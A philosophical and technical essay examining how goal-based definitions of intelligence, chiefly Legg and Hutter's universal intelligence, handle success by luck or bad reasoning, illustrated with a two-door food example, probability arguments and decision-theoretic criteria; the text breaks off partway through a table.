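# Luck and bad reasons in definitions of intelligence based on achieving goals

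## Defining intelligence by the achievement of goals

Intelligence has no standard definition. Psychologists have proposed dozens, most of them with people in mind, and artificial intelligence researchers have added more that are meant to cover animals and machines as well. Under many of these later definitions, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goals. But an agent can achieve a goal through luck or bad reasoning, and someone who looks only at the result will still see a success.

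Two definitions of this kind have become standard references. John McCarthy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), written for lay readers, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and adds that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) compares ten definitions from psychologists. In those definitions, an individual does well or badly in some environment with respect to an objective, and has to learn because nobody can know the environment fully in advance. Legg and Hutter drew from them a definition similar to McCarthy's: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

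*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions, 18 of them by AI researchers, and many of these refer to goals or success. Ben Goertzel's is "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Ray Kurzweil's adds that the agent must use limited resources, including time, as well as possible. J. S. Albus more carefully defines an intelligent system as one that acts appropriately under uncertainty, where an appropriate action is one that increases the probability of success. His definition allows a good action to fail, a possibility that most of the others do not mention.

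This kind of definition appeals partly because it is broad. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on any particular senses, goals or hardware, so that it would apply equally to a dog, a fly and a chess program. A list of mental abilities cannot easily do that. They discuss a well-known statement, signed by 52 experts, that describes intelligence through abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Without rejecting it, they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and add that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect. Lists also tend to use terms that need defining themselves. If intelligence is the ability to think abstractly, as the psychologist Lewis Terman proposed, somebody still has to define abstract thinking.

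The other attraction is that a tester doesn't need to know what goes on inside the agent. She gives it a goal and watches whether it succeeds. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without pursuing any goal, but its intelligence would then be unobservable and, in their view, of no practical consequence.

McCarthy answered "Not yet" when asked whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not refer to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He also remarked that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting huge amounts of computation for understanding. So the word "computational" in his definition refers to something inside the agent, which Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention. For McCarthy, a win at chess did not settle how much of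 it a program had.

### The basic terms

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, and a description of it gives its response to each sequence of actions. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action after every sequence of observations and actions. A history is one complete sequence of actions and observations, including whether the agent reached the goal.

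A goal is a condition that each history either meets or does not meet. Legg and Hutter use a finer measure, a numerical reward that the agent receives at every step. They use reward for the same reason that animal trainers use treats, which is that nobody can explain a task to a rat in words. A yes-or-no goal is the special case in which the reward is 1 for meeting the condition and 0 otherwise. In an interview published by AIhub, Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), adopted McCarthy's definition and called reward the modern way to formulate the goal.

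Sutton has also worried about what it means for a thing to have a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a page of reading notes on Sutton's 2016 essay about McCarthy's definition, gives the answer Sutton took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal when an observer understands it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. Someone living in a house will find it more useful to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room warm, while a technician repairing it will find it more useful to think about the parts. On this view, the goal comes from the observer. That works well enough for an outside test, since the tester names the condition, but it also means an agent can meet the goal without having anything like it in mind.

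In a deterministic environment, the same actions always produce the same history, while in a stochastic environment they can produce different histories, each with some probability. Legg and Hutter illustrate a stochastic environment with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. The best policy is to guess one head every time, but a player who follows it still loses half the rounds on average.

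### Two doors

The smallest case that shows what can go wrong has two doors, with food behind one of them. The agent's goal is to find the food, and it opens one door.

An outcome-based definition judges intelligence only by whether, or how well, an agent achieves its goals. Under the simplest such definition, an agent is intelligent if it reached its goal. Neither McCarthy nor Legg and Hutter would accept this as it stands. Both their definitions refer to an ability, which a single success does not establish, and Legg and Hutter turn theirs into a formula that averages over many environments. The simplest definition is still the right place to start, because every refinement has to fix something in it.

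Suppose somebody hides food behind one of two doors at random each morning, with a 90% chance of choosing the right-hand door, and two agents have watched this for months. One agent opens the right-hand door, and the other opens the left-hand door for no reason. On one day in ten, the second agent eats and the first goes hungry. Under the simplest definition, the second agent's poor choice is then intelligent and the first agent's good choice is not. Legg and Hutter recognize this problem and call this kind of success "dumb luck".

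An agent can also succeed for a bad reason when chance plays no part. Consider a deterministic environment in which food is behind the left door every day. An agent that opens that door because it believes left-hand doors bring good fortune will find the food every day until somebody moves it. Its record will be identical to that of an agent that finds the food by smell. The first agent's choice is correct, but it rests on a bad reason, meaning a false belief, an invalid inference or an irrelevant cue.

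More trials would expose success that comes from luck, but not success that comes despite bad reasons. Over a month of trials, the agent that opens the left door against the odds would eat on only about three days out of thirty, while the superstitious agent in the deterministic case would keep succeeding.

### Success that comes from wealth or power

A third, separate complaint, often made alongside these two, is that the definition conflates intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and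 that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mostly from authority and from the trust that gets large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, by contrast, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor.

In the doors example, an agent with money opens one door and pays somebody to open the other, so it gets the food whichever door the food is behind. This involves no luck, and the agent's reasoning is sound. The objection is that it succeeded because of its money, and an equally intelligent but poor agent would have had to choose one door.

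This complaint can be answered fairly well, at least in principle, by comparing agents from the same starting position. In Legg and Hutter's framework the agent is only a rule for choosing actions, so a fortune or a high office belongs to the environment, and a fair comparison puts both agents in the same environments. Stalin's career is a single history from a position that hardly anyone else has held. One reader who replied to Patel asked whether Trump would be more effective at achieving his goals with ten more IQ points. That is a better question because it keeps the office fixed and changes only the agent. McCarthy's phrase "computational part" similarly excludes the parts of the ability to achieve goals that come from muscle or money.

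The separation is hard to make in practice, because winning people's trust is partly a skill, and no one can rerun the twentieth century with a different man in Stalin's place to find out how much that skill mattered. A longer reply, under a crosspost of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a system with a physicist's grasp of theory and a politician's grasp of people, running in thousands of cooperating copies, would gain power. The reply may well be right that intelligence leads to power, but it doesn't address Patel's objection to the definition, which concerns inferring intelligence from power.

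Correcting for wealth does not solve the problems of luck and bad reasons. If every agent at the two doors has the same resources, the one that guessed against the odds still eats on the day it gets lucky, and the superstitious one still eats every day.

### The dispute in 2026

Nearly twenty years later, researchers still start from the goal-based definition and still disagree about it. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (January 2026) lists five established definitions, with Legg and Hutter's first, without choosing among them, and calls intelligence elusive to define objectively. It looks for properties that would satisfy all five: motivation, the ability to predict the results of actions, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (April 2026) also says that no consensus exists, and proposes a definition that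 doesn't use goals. Its measure is meant to capture the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, whatever the goals are.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) makes the criticism that applies most directly to the two doors. Chen, at the University of Tokyo, wants a definition that allows fair comparison between people and AI systems. He examines six candidates against four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity.

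One of his objections is that Legg and Hutter's approach, which he groups with definitions of intelligence as adaptation, counts too many things as intelligent. Some viruses infect several host species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing and high pressure. This objection works better against defining intelligence as adaptation than against defining it as the achievement of goals. A tardigrade achieves one goal, staying alive, in many environments, but it would do nothing useful in the game with the two coins. Legg and Hutter recognized the problem themselves, and joked that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by number of offspring.

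Chen illustrates his other, deeper objection with the marshmallow experiment, in which children who hold off eating a sweet receive more sweets later. If the tester scores the reward at each moment, the child who eats the sweet immediately scores higher, which seems wrong. If she scores it at the end, the child who waited scores higher, but she cannot tell whether the child foresaw the larger reward or just happened to do better by waiting. Legg and Hutter avoid the first problem because they count reward over the whole history, and so give no special credit for eating the sweet immediately. They still face the second problem, because a total reward doesn't show whether it was achieved by foresight or luck.

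Some definitions based on goals avoid this problem. Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Adaptation in his sense refers more to the effort than to the outcome, so an intelligent system may do everything right and fail. Chen reports that this was the most popular of nine definitions in a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers, with 56 per cent agreeing or strongly agreeing.

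Chen's own definition of intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Requiring the benefit to come from the prediction is supposed to restore the missing link between what the agent foresaw and what it got. This rules out the lucky guesser, whose meal does not count because it opened the left door without predicting anything. But the superstitious agent satisfies the definition, since it correctly predicts every time that the food is behind the left door and eats because it acted on that prediction. Chen says elsewhere that accurate prediction of the slower, deliberate kind needs sound logical reasoning, and the superstitious agent would fail the definition if that were part of it. However, his suggested test would not detect bad reasoning. He would ask a laundry robot when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, and then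 measure how wet they are at the end. A robot that forecast the weather from an irrelevant cue would get full marks for as long as the cue and the rain kept coinciding.

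## Success by chance in a stochastic environment

The argument from luck against the simplest outcome-based definition is short enough to set out as premises.

1. Under this definition, any action that reaches the goal is intelligent.
2. In a stochastic environment, a poor action sometimes reaches the goal.
3. So under this definition, some poor actions are intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 only restates the definition, so anyone who keeps the definition must deny that a poor action can reach the goal. This denial is more plausible than it sounds. If the food was behind the right-hand door, opening that door was in one sense the right thing to do, just as 7 was the right number to bet on if the roulette ball landed on 7. A defender of the definition could argue that no other sense matters.

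The argument is harder to resist in a version that doesn't use the word "poor". In this version, 1,000 identical agents each face their own pair of doors, and the food is behind the left-hand door with probability 0.9. All the agents have the same evidence of this, and all of them open the left-hand door. About 900 find food and about 100 do not. Under the definition, the 900 acted intelligently and the 100 did not, although they all have the same policy and knowledge and differ only in what was behind their doors. If intelligence is a property of the agent, a definition that classifies identical agents differently measures something other than intelligence.

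### The pedestrian and the cargo door

The 100 hungry agents chose sensibly and failed. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, give the classic example of this. A man walking along the Champs-Élysées sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross. Meanwhile, at 33,000 feet, a cargo door falls off an airliner, and it flattens him before he gets to the other side. (A footnote cites a 1989 newspaper report about door latches on Boeing 747s, so the hazard was not pure invention.)

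Russell and Norvig think the man was not irrational to cross the street, because rationality concerns the success an agent can expect given what it has perceived. Crossing an empty street nearly always works, and he could not have foreseen the falling door. Someone with radar for falling doors, or a steel cage strong enough to repel them, would have been more successful but no more rational. On their account, whether an action is rational depends on the measure of success, what the agent has perceived so far, what it knows about the environment and the actions open to it, but not on the actual result.

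Their main reason comes from engineering. If the specification requires an intelligent agent to always do what turns out best, nobody can build one without a way to see the future. That is a good reason for designers, but a weaker one for someone who only wants to measure intelligence. For that person, the argument from identical agents is stronger.

Russell and Norvig argue that judging agents by what they have perceived does not excuse carelessness. A man who steps into a busy road without looking has not perceived the approaching truck, but crossing without looking is too risky to be rational. A rational agent would have looked first, because looking improves its expected performance. An agent is therefore responsible for evidence it should have gathered as well as for the evidence it has.

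### How far luck can go

In an environment where the food is behind the left-hand door with probability 0.9 each day and behind the right-hand door otherwise, one agent always opens the left-hand door and another always opens the right-hand door. Exactly one of them finds the food each day. The agent that opens the right-hand door can get ahead only by luck, and the probability that it is ahead falls from 10% after one day to 2.8% after three days and 0.9% after five.

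Success by chance lasts longer when there are many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each independently guess ten tosses of a fair coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that all 1,000 make at least one mistake is (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 38%, so the chance that at least one agent has a perfect record is about 62%. With 10,000 agents, it is almost certain.

Now suppose that one of the 1,000 agents can foresee the coin. It will have a perfect record, but on average the other 999 will produce almost one perfect record between them. If an agent picked at random got all ten right, the chance that it is the one with foresight is therefore only about 51%. Requiring ten successes instead of one makes success by luck rarer, but how strongly a perfect record indicates ability still depends on how many agents were guessing and how common real ability is among them.

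### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, proposed measuring an agent's success by the share of possible outcomes that the agent would consider at least as good as the actual one. Optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share. The agent has exerted one bit of optimization power if half of the possible outcomes are at least as good, two bits if a quarter are, and about 20 bits if one in a million are.

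The share is also the probability of doing at least this well if the outcome were random. So the measure reflects how surprising the result would be if nothing had been steering towards it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a play as good as Shakespeare's, which someone shuffling letters at random would not produce in a trillion attempts.

A lottery winner is an awkward case for optimization power as a measure of ability. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, only one of the 13,983,816 possible combinations wins the jackpot. A player who wins with her children's birthdays scores 23.7 bits, while the agent that foresaw ten coin tosses scores only 10.

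Yudkowsky's account can deal with the lottery winner in several ways. He treats a high number as evidence that something was aiming at the result, but that evidence can be outweighed. With millions of tickets sold, it is no surprise that somebody won, and it was very improbable to begin with that this particular player could foresee the draw. He also allows that, where the probabilities are known, one can rate a plan by its expected value instead of its outcome. Buying a ticket then rates badly, because lotteries generally pay out less than they take in. He also reserves the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization across many domains, which one jackpot does not show.

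Another repair is to average the bits over many repetitions. The player gets 23.7 bits about once in 14 million draws. Otherwise she gets none, because every possible outcome is at least as good as losing. Her average is less than two millionths of a bit, which looks right. But the average can never fall below zero, so guessing always gets a positive score. Suppose the food is equally likely to be behind either door. An agent that guesses gets one bit when it is right and none when it is wrong, so it averages half a bit without any ability. A fair score would have to subtract the average expected from chance alone.

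### Expected performance and the Legg–Hutter formula

The main reply to the argument from luck is to judge agents by expected performance instead of the actual outcome. Expected performance is the average result of a policy, with each history weighted by its probability. Opening the left-hand door has an expected performance of 0.9 and opening the right-hand door 0.1, whether or not the agent eats today, so an agent that opens the right-hand door and happens to eat gets no credit for its luck. Albus's definition, which is based on whether an action increases the probability of success, already worked roughly like this.

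Legg and Hutter turn the idea into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent's policy. It can include random choices, so formally it gives a probability for each possible next action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward, again after everything that has happened so far.
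- V(π, μ) is the expected performance of the policy in that environment. To find it, add up the rewards in each possible history, multiply the total by the probability of that history, and add the results. Legg and Hutter require that the rewards in a history never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all environments that meet this requirement and whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
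- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

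The environments are weighted because E is infinite, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

An agent gets no credit for luck in V. Suppose the environment with the two doors needs 10 bits to describe. A policy of opening the left-hand door then adds 0.9/1,024 to the agent's universal intelligence, and a policy of opening the right-hand door adds 0.1/1,024, regardless of what happens on any particular morning.

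The sum over environments deals with a different sort of luck, that of having a fixed habit that happens to suit the place. An agent that always opens left-hand doors, for no reason, has an expected performance of 0.9 here, the same as an agent that studied the doors first. But E also contains the mirror-image environment, in which the food is on the right with probability 0.9, and a program for that one should be about as short. There, the agent with the habit manages only 0.1. Its average over the pair is 0.5, which it could have had by tossing a coin. An agent that watches where the food turns up and then goes to the commoner side will, given enough days, get close to 0.9 in both. (To respect the limit on total reward, each meal in a test of 100 days would count as 1/100.)

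### Balanced environments

Legg and Hutter expect a random agent to have the lowest universal intelligence of any agent that is not actively trying to fail, because it does not exploit even simple regularities. They add that its score need not be low in every environment. In one of their examples, an extremely complex environment gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing.

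An environment that gives every agent the same reward is harmless in the complete formula, because it adds the same amount to every agent's total. But a practical test can use only a few environments. If several of them happen to give every agent a high reward, all the scores will be high, and comparing them with scores from a sample with lower rewards would be misleading.

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to turn the definition into a test that an examiner could run in practice and stop at any time with a usable score. They argue that reliable results from a small sample require environments that discriminate between agents, react immediately and are balanced in their expected score, so that combining the results makes sense. A natural way to balance an environment is to allow negative rewards and set them so that the expected total reward of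 an agent acting at random is zero.

Their chimpanzee example can be adapted to illustrate this. The chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the corresponding button. Pressing at random earns a banana one time in three. If the chimpanzee also loses half a banana for each mistake, random pressing earns on average 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0, while a chimpanzee that has worked out the rule still earns a whole banana every time. At the two doors, the corresponding rewards would be +1 for finding the food and −1 for missing it. Opening a door at random then has an expected reward of 0, opening the left-hand door 0.8, and opening the right-hand door −0.8.

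This makes zero mean "no better than guessing", which removes the half-bit given for guessing under averaged optimization power. But it corrects only the averages. An agent that opens the right-hand door when the food is less likely to be there, and finds it anyway, still gets +1 for the day. Over ten days, an agent that acts at random typically finishes about three points above or below zero.

### Policies and single decisions

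The argument from luck was about one choice on one morning, but the formula rates a whole policy. Suppose an agent opens the left-hand door for 99 days and then, on a whim, opens the right-hand door on the hundredth. Its expected performance per day is 0.892, compared with 0.9 for an agent that always opens the left-hand door. The bad decision barely changes the policy's rating, and the rating doesn't show whether the agent acted intelligently on day 100.

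One can extend the reply to single decisions by rating each action, rather than the whole policy, according to the result the agent can expect from that point on if it takes that action. Opening the right-hand door on day 100 then correctly gets a rating of 0.1 for that day.

In longer tasks, this rating depends on what the agent does next. Legg and Hutter describe an agent at the bottom of a playground slide that can rest there for a tiny reward or climb up for none. From the top it always slides back down, which brings a reward sixteen times what resting would have brought at that step. Climbing is a mistake if only the next reward counts, but clearly better if the next two do. A chess player who sacrifices a queen, by contrast, has to find the follow-up herself, so the move can be excellent if she would find it and a blunder if she would not. Whoever rates the move has to decide whether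 to assume the player's own later moves or the best possible ones. Either is defensible, but the choice can change the rating.

### Where the probabilities come from

Calling a success lucky requires knowing or assuming how probable it was. In the example of the two doors, that probability is given. Outside such examples, someone has to supply it, and it matters whether it describes the environment or the agent's evidence about the environment.

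An agent that has not yet observed anything must choose between two doors, and the right-hand door gives it a 0.1 chance of success. Choosing that door is poor given the true probabilities, but as good as choosing the other given the agent's evidence, which favours neither. Russell and Norvig judge the choice by the evidence, so they don't count it against the agent. In Legg and Hutter's formula, V uses the true probabilities of each environment, but the sum also includes the mirror-image environment, where the right-hand door is the good one. If the two environments have about equal weight, the agent's total across them is about the same whichever door it chooses first. An agent can also be lucky through ignorance alone, when nothing in the environment is random.

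Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, dispute the weights. They welcome the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They note that the formula has the form of Bayesian decision theory, in which a decision maker assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and maximizes the average result. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones, and they observe that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature.

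Legg and Hutter's defence appeals partly to what people already count as intelligent. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A polynomial that also fits these four numbers gives 58 as the next, but nobody marks 58 as correct. The example supports a preference for simplicity as part of the ordinary idea of intelligence, but it does not show that simple environments are more probable, which Dominitz and Manski doubt. If they are right, the formula still gives an average, but there is no particular reason to expect that level of performance in the actual world.

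The choice of reference computer also makes the score somewhat arbitrary. Changing the computer alters the weights by at most a constant factor, but it can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, and found that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to the choice. They concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

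Dominitz and Manski also describe two criteria that don't require probabilities for the possible states. Under maximin, a decision maker chooses the action whose worst result is best. Under minimax regret, they choose the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest.

These criteria can disagree with an average about which choice was the lucky one. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of food on the left is either 0.4 or 0.9, and it must choose one door without tossing a coin. The left-hand door gives it a chance of at least 0.4, while the right-hand door might give it only 0.1, so maximin favours the left. Minimax regret also favours the left, because the agent can lose at most 0.2 relative to the better choice by opening the left-hand door (when the chances are 0.4 on the left and 0.6 on the right), but can lose 0.8 by opening the right-hand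 door. But a Bayesian who thinks 0.9 has only a 10% chance of being correct will average the chances to 0.45 on the left and 0.55 on the right, and open the right-hand door. If the food is there, whether that was good judgement or luck depends on the criterion. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory does not treat any of these criteria as more intelligent than the others. For them, intelligence shows in working out realistically which states are possible, though they admit that "realistic" is hard to define.

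### Averages from a few runs

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, nobody could calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating environments at random, running the agent in each and combining the scores. Any such estimate comes from a finite number of trials, so luck again affects the result.

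How much luck affects a test's results depends on the number of runs and the difference between the agents' success rates. If one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and a tester gives each ten independent runs, the worse agent will finish ahead about 25% of the time and they will tie about 16% of the time. With 100 runs each, the worse agent will finish ahead about 7% of the time, and with 1,000 runs each, it almost never will.

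Luck can affect a person's results more than skill does for a good part of a career. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, model an investor's results as a steady yearly gain, which represents skill, plus random fluctuations, which represent luck. The effect of skill grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. Skill therefore becomes the larger effect after a number of years equal to the square of the ratio of the fluctuations to the gain. For typical investments, with a gain of 5 to 10% a year and fluctuations of 20 to 30%, this takes between 4 and 36 years.

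The same reasoning applies to the doors. When the food is on the left with probability 0.9, skill overtakes luck on the first day. If the probability were 0.51, it would take about 2,500 days, or nearly seven years.

Sornette and colleagues also simulated populations of investors who differed both in skill and in how much risk they took. Rewarding the top tenth worked worst when there was little time to judge, because over short periods the top tenth included many people who had taken large risks and succeeded. In one simulated population, an employer who had a year or less to decide did better by choosing from the third to fifth tenths. Choosing the most successful investors was better only after that. The model assumes that skill and risk stay constant, which makes them easier to measure. In a changing market, an investor's early results are a weaker guide to later ones, so waiting longer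 may not help as much as the formula suggests.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept the same trade-off in their test, whose score becomes more reliable the longer the examiner runs it. That is probably the best one can do. Using expected performance removes luck from the definition of intelligence, but the tester still has to run enough trials to keep luck from affecting the measured score.

### Winning and expecting to win

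People have long argued about whether judging agents by expected performance is too lenient. Yudkowsky once summed up his view of rationality in the slogan that rationalists should win. Critics objected that winning is an outcome and not an action. They said a rational agent can only do what gives it the best prospects and will sometimes lose, so the slogan should have been about maximizing expected results.

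Yudkowsky answered that in practice people defend ruined plans by saying that their expected performance was excellent. He meant that someone who systematically loses to people whose methods he considers irrational should reconsider what he calls rational. He did not mean that every loss is a sign of irrationality. Others added that an agent that cared about its expectations rather than its results could satisfy itself by believing that its lottery ticket would win.

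Much of this disagreement goes away once we count the losses. Suppose someone says that his plan works nine times out of ten, and it fails. That would happen 10% of the time even if he were right, so the failure is weak evidence against him. If the plan fails five times in a row, and the attempts are independent, the probability of that by his own figure is 1 in 100,000, so it is far more reasonable to doubt the figure than to attribute the failures to bad luck. The pedestrian on the Champs-Élysées is like the person whose plan failed once, while a trading firm that loses money every year and blames the market is like the person whose plan failed five times.

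The slogan originally concerned a harder case, Newcomb's problem, in which more trials do not help. A being that has correctly predicted people's choices 99 times out of 100 offers a player two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and contains $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The player can take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

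If the player treats her choice as evidence of what the being predicted, taking the opaque box alone has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. But the being has already filled the boxes, so her choice cannot change the chance that the million is there. Whatever that chance is, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. Many philosophers therefore recommend taking both. Yudkowsky objects that people who follow this advice predictably leave with less money.

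Both sides maximize expected value, but they disagree about whether to calculate it from what the choice indicates or only from what the choice causes. A tester who averaged the winnings of past players would rate taking one box above taking both. A defender of taking both would reply that the players who took one box had more money in front of them before they chose.

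## What deterministic environments remove and what they leave

A definition of intelligence can also deal with luck by counting only results in deterministic environments. Chance events then can't make a poor choice succeed, and there seems to be nothing to average. But this removes less luck than one might expect, because an agent that doesn't know which deterministic environment it is in still has to guess.

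### One policy, one history

Formally, a deterministic environment is a function e that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next observation. A deterministic policy π takes the same record, including that observation, and returns the next action. Together they generate a history step by step:

o₁ = e(), a₁ = π(o₁), o₂ = e(o₁, a₁), a₂ = π(o₁, a₁, o₂), and so on.

When the environment and the policy are both deterministic, the earlier terms of a history determine the next one, so each policy produces exactly one history in each environment. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, notes that the earlier observations can be dropped from the environment's inputs, since they follow from the earlier actions. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a door can produce two different histories in the same deterministic environment, so it can still be lucky in how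 the coin lands.

When the policy and the environment are both deterministic, whether the policy reaches the goal depends only on the two of them, and repeating the trial from the start gives the same result. A tester who needed 1,000 runs to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one now needs only one run in each environment. And if 1,000 identical agents face the same environment, they all reach the goal or all fail, so the definition gives no grounds for counting some of them as intelligent and others not.

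The agent's problem can also become very easy. Hutter considers an agent with a finite life in a deterministic environment that is completely known. One can find its best policy by checking every possible sequence of actions, and ten mornings at the two doors give only 1,024. Hutter finds this unremarkable because his assumption, which he calls unrealistic, "has trivialized everything". He assumes that the environment is both deterministic and known, and the problem becomes easy mostly because the environment is known.

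Determinism also lets an agent succeed without observing its environment. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari games on which researchers test AI agents. Originally, every game started from the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes how agents could therefore memorize an effective sequence of actions and match the best scores of the time while ignoring the screen. The paper recommends "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorized sequence then soon fails, as it would in most problems outside the games.

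### Alexander's elections

Alexander (2019) proves in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that, for any agent in any deterministic environment, a second agent can earn exactly the same total reward by repeating a fixed list of the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. A single deterministic environment therefore cannot measure intelligence.

Alexander instead compares agents across an infinite sequence of deterministic environments and treats the environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever of two agents earns more total reward in it, or for a tie. The margin doesn't matter, so an extra reward of 10,000 counts the same as an extra 0.00001.

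He then needs a rule for deciding the election. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a central result in the theory of voting, shows that with finitely many voters any rule meeting certain mild conditions makes one voter a dictator. Here a dictator would be a single environment that decides every comparison, which is what Alexander has just ruled out. With infinitely many voters there are other rules, and each corresponds to a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which specifies which groups of voters are winning blocs:

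- The empty group is not a winning bloc.
- A winning bloc that gains voters is still a winning bloc.
- For any group, either the group or everyone outside it is a winning bloc.
- The voters that two winning blocs have in common are also a winning bloc.

The last condition keeps the comparisons consistent. If one winning bloc ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, the voters who belong to both blocs rank A above C, so A beats C.

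Alexander restricts both agents and environments to deterministic ones because he wants a notion of intelligence simple enough for proving general theorems. In one theorem, agent A is more intelligent than A′, and B is more intelligent than B′. A team that acts as A if its first observation is an even number, and as B if it is odd, is then more intelligent than a team formed from A′ and B′ in the same way. Alexander doubts that anyone could prove something similar about chess ratings, which are far more practical but depend on the order in which players win and lose.

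Oddly, his method must rate one of two equally blind agents at the two doors as more intelligent than the other. Suppose the food is on the left in every even-numbered environment and on the right in every odd-numbered one. One agent always opens the left-hand door, and the other always opens the right-hand door. The even-numbered environments count as votes for the first agent and the odd-numbered ones as votes for the second. Exactly one of these groups must be a winning bloc, so the agents cannot tie.

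Alexander could answer that the ultrafilter is a parameter representing people's choices about which environments matter, and that different choices may measure different types of intelligence. That is reasonable, but it means that the choice of ultrafilter, rather than determinism, settles which blind habit deserves credit. The comparison is also impossible to carry out in practice, because logicians have proved that ultrafilters of the kind he needs exist but that nobody can give an explicit example of one.

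### Dobrev's worlds

Dobrev (2025), in *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies This Definition*, starts with deterministic worlds and then considers others. He defines a world as a set of internal states, an initial state, and a function f that takes the current state and the agent's action and returns an observation and a new state. The agent sees only the observation. A deterministic policy in such a world produces one "completed life", and its success is roughly the number of good observations minus the number of bad ones, divided by the life's length.

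Dobrev argues that nobody can say how well to expect a policy to do without some idea of which worlds are possible. He therefore needs a language for describing worlds, and takes a computable deterministic function as the standard one. A world has complexity k if a Turing machine (an idealized computer) with k states can run it, with similar limits on the machine's alphabet and starting state. There are only finitely many such worlds for each k.

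The best policy chooses the action with the best average result across all worlds of complexity k that fit the agent's life so far, counting each world equally. Dobrev then takes the limit as k grows. He defines AI as any computable policy that comes close enough to the best one.

Suppose ten worlds fit what an agent has seen at the two doors, and tomorrow the food will be on the left in nine of them and on the right in one. If only tomorrow counts, with +1 for food and −1 for none, the average results are again 0.8 for the left door and −0.8 for the right. Nothing in any of the ten worlds is random, and the averages come only from counting worlds. An agent that opens the right door and eats, because its actual world is the one with food on the right, gets no credit for that. Dobrev's definition deals with this kind of luck by averaging over what the agent doesn't know, and the determinism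 of the worlds plays no part in it.

### Coin flips fixed in advance

Dobrev's averaging works because a stochastic environment can be rewritten as a set of deterministic ones. Suppose an environment flips a coin n times. Each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of results, if fixed in advance, gives a deterministic environment. If we pick one of these environments at random before the agent starts, giving each the probability of its sequence, and don't tell the agent which we picked, the agent is in the same position as in the original environment.

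Three mornings at the doors, with the food on the left with probability 0.9 each day, become eight deterministic environments:

| Mornings with food on the left | Number of environments | Probability of each | Meals if always opening left | Meals if always opening right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.729 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.081 | 2 | 1 |
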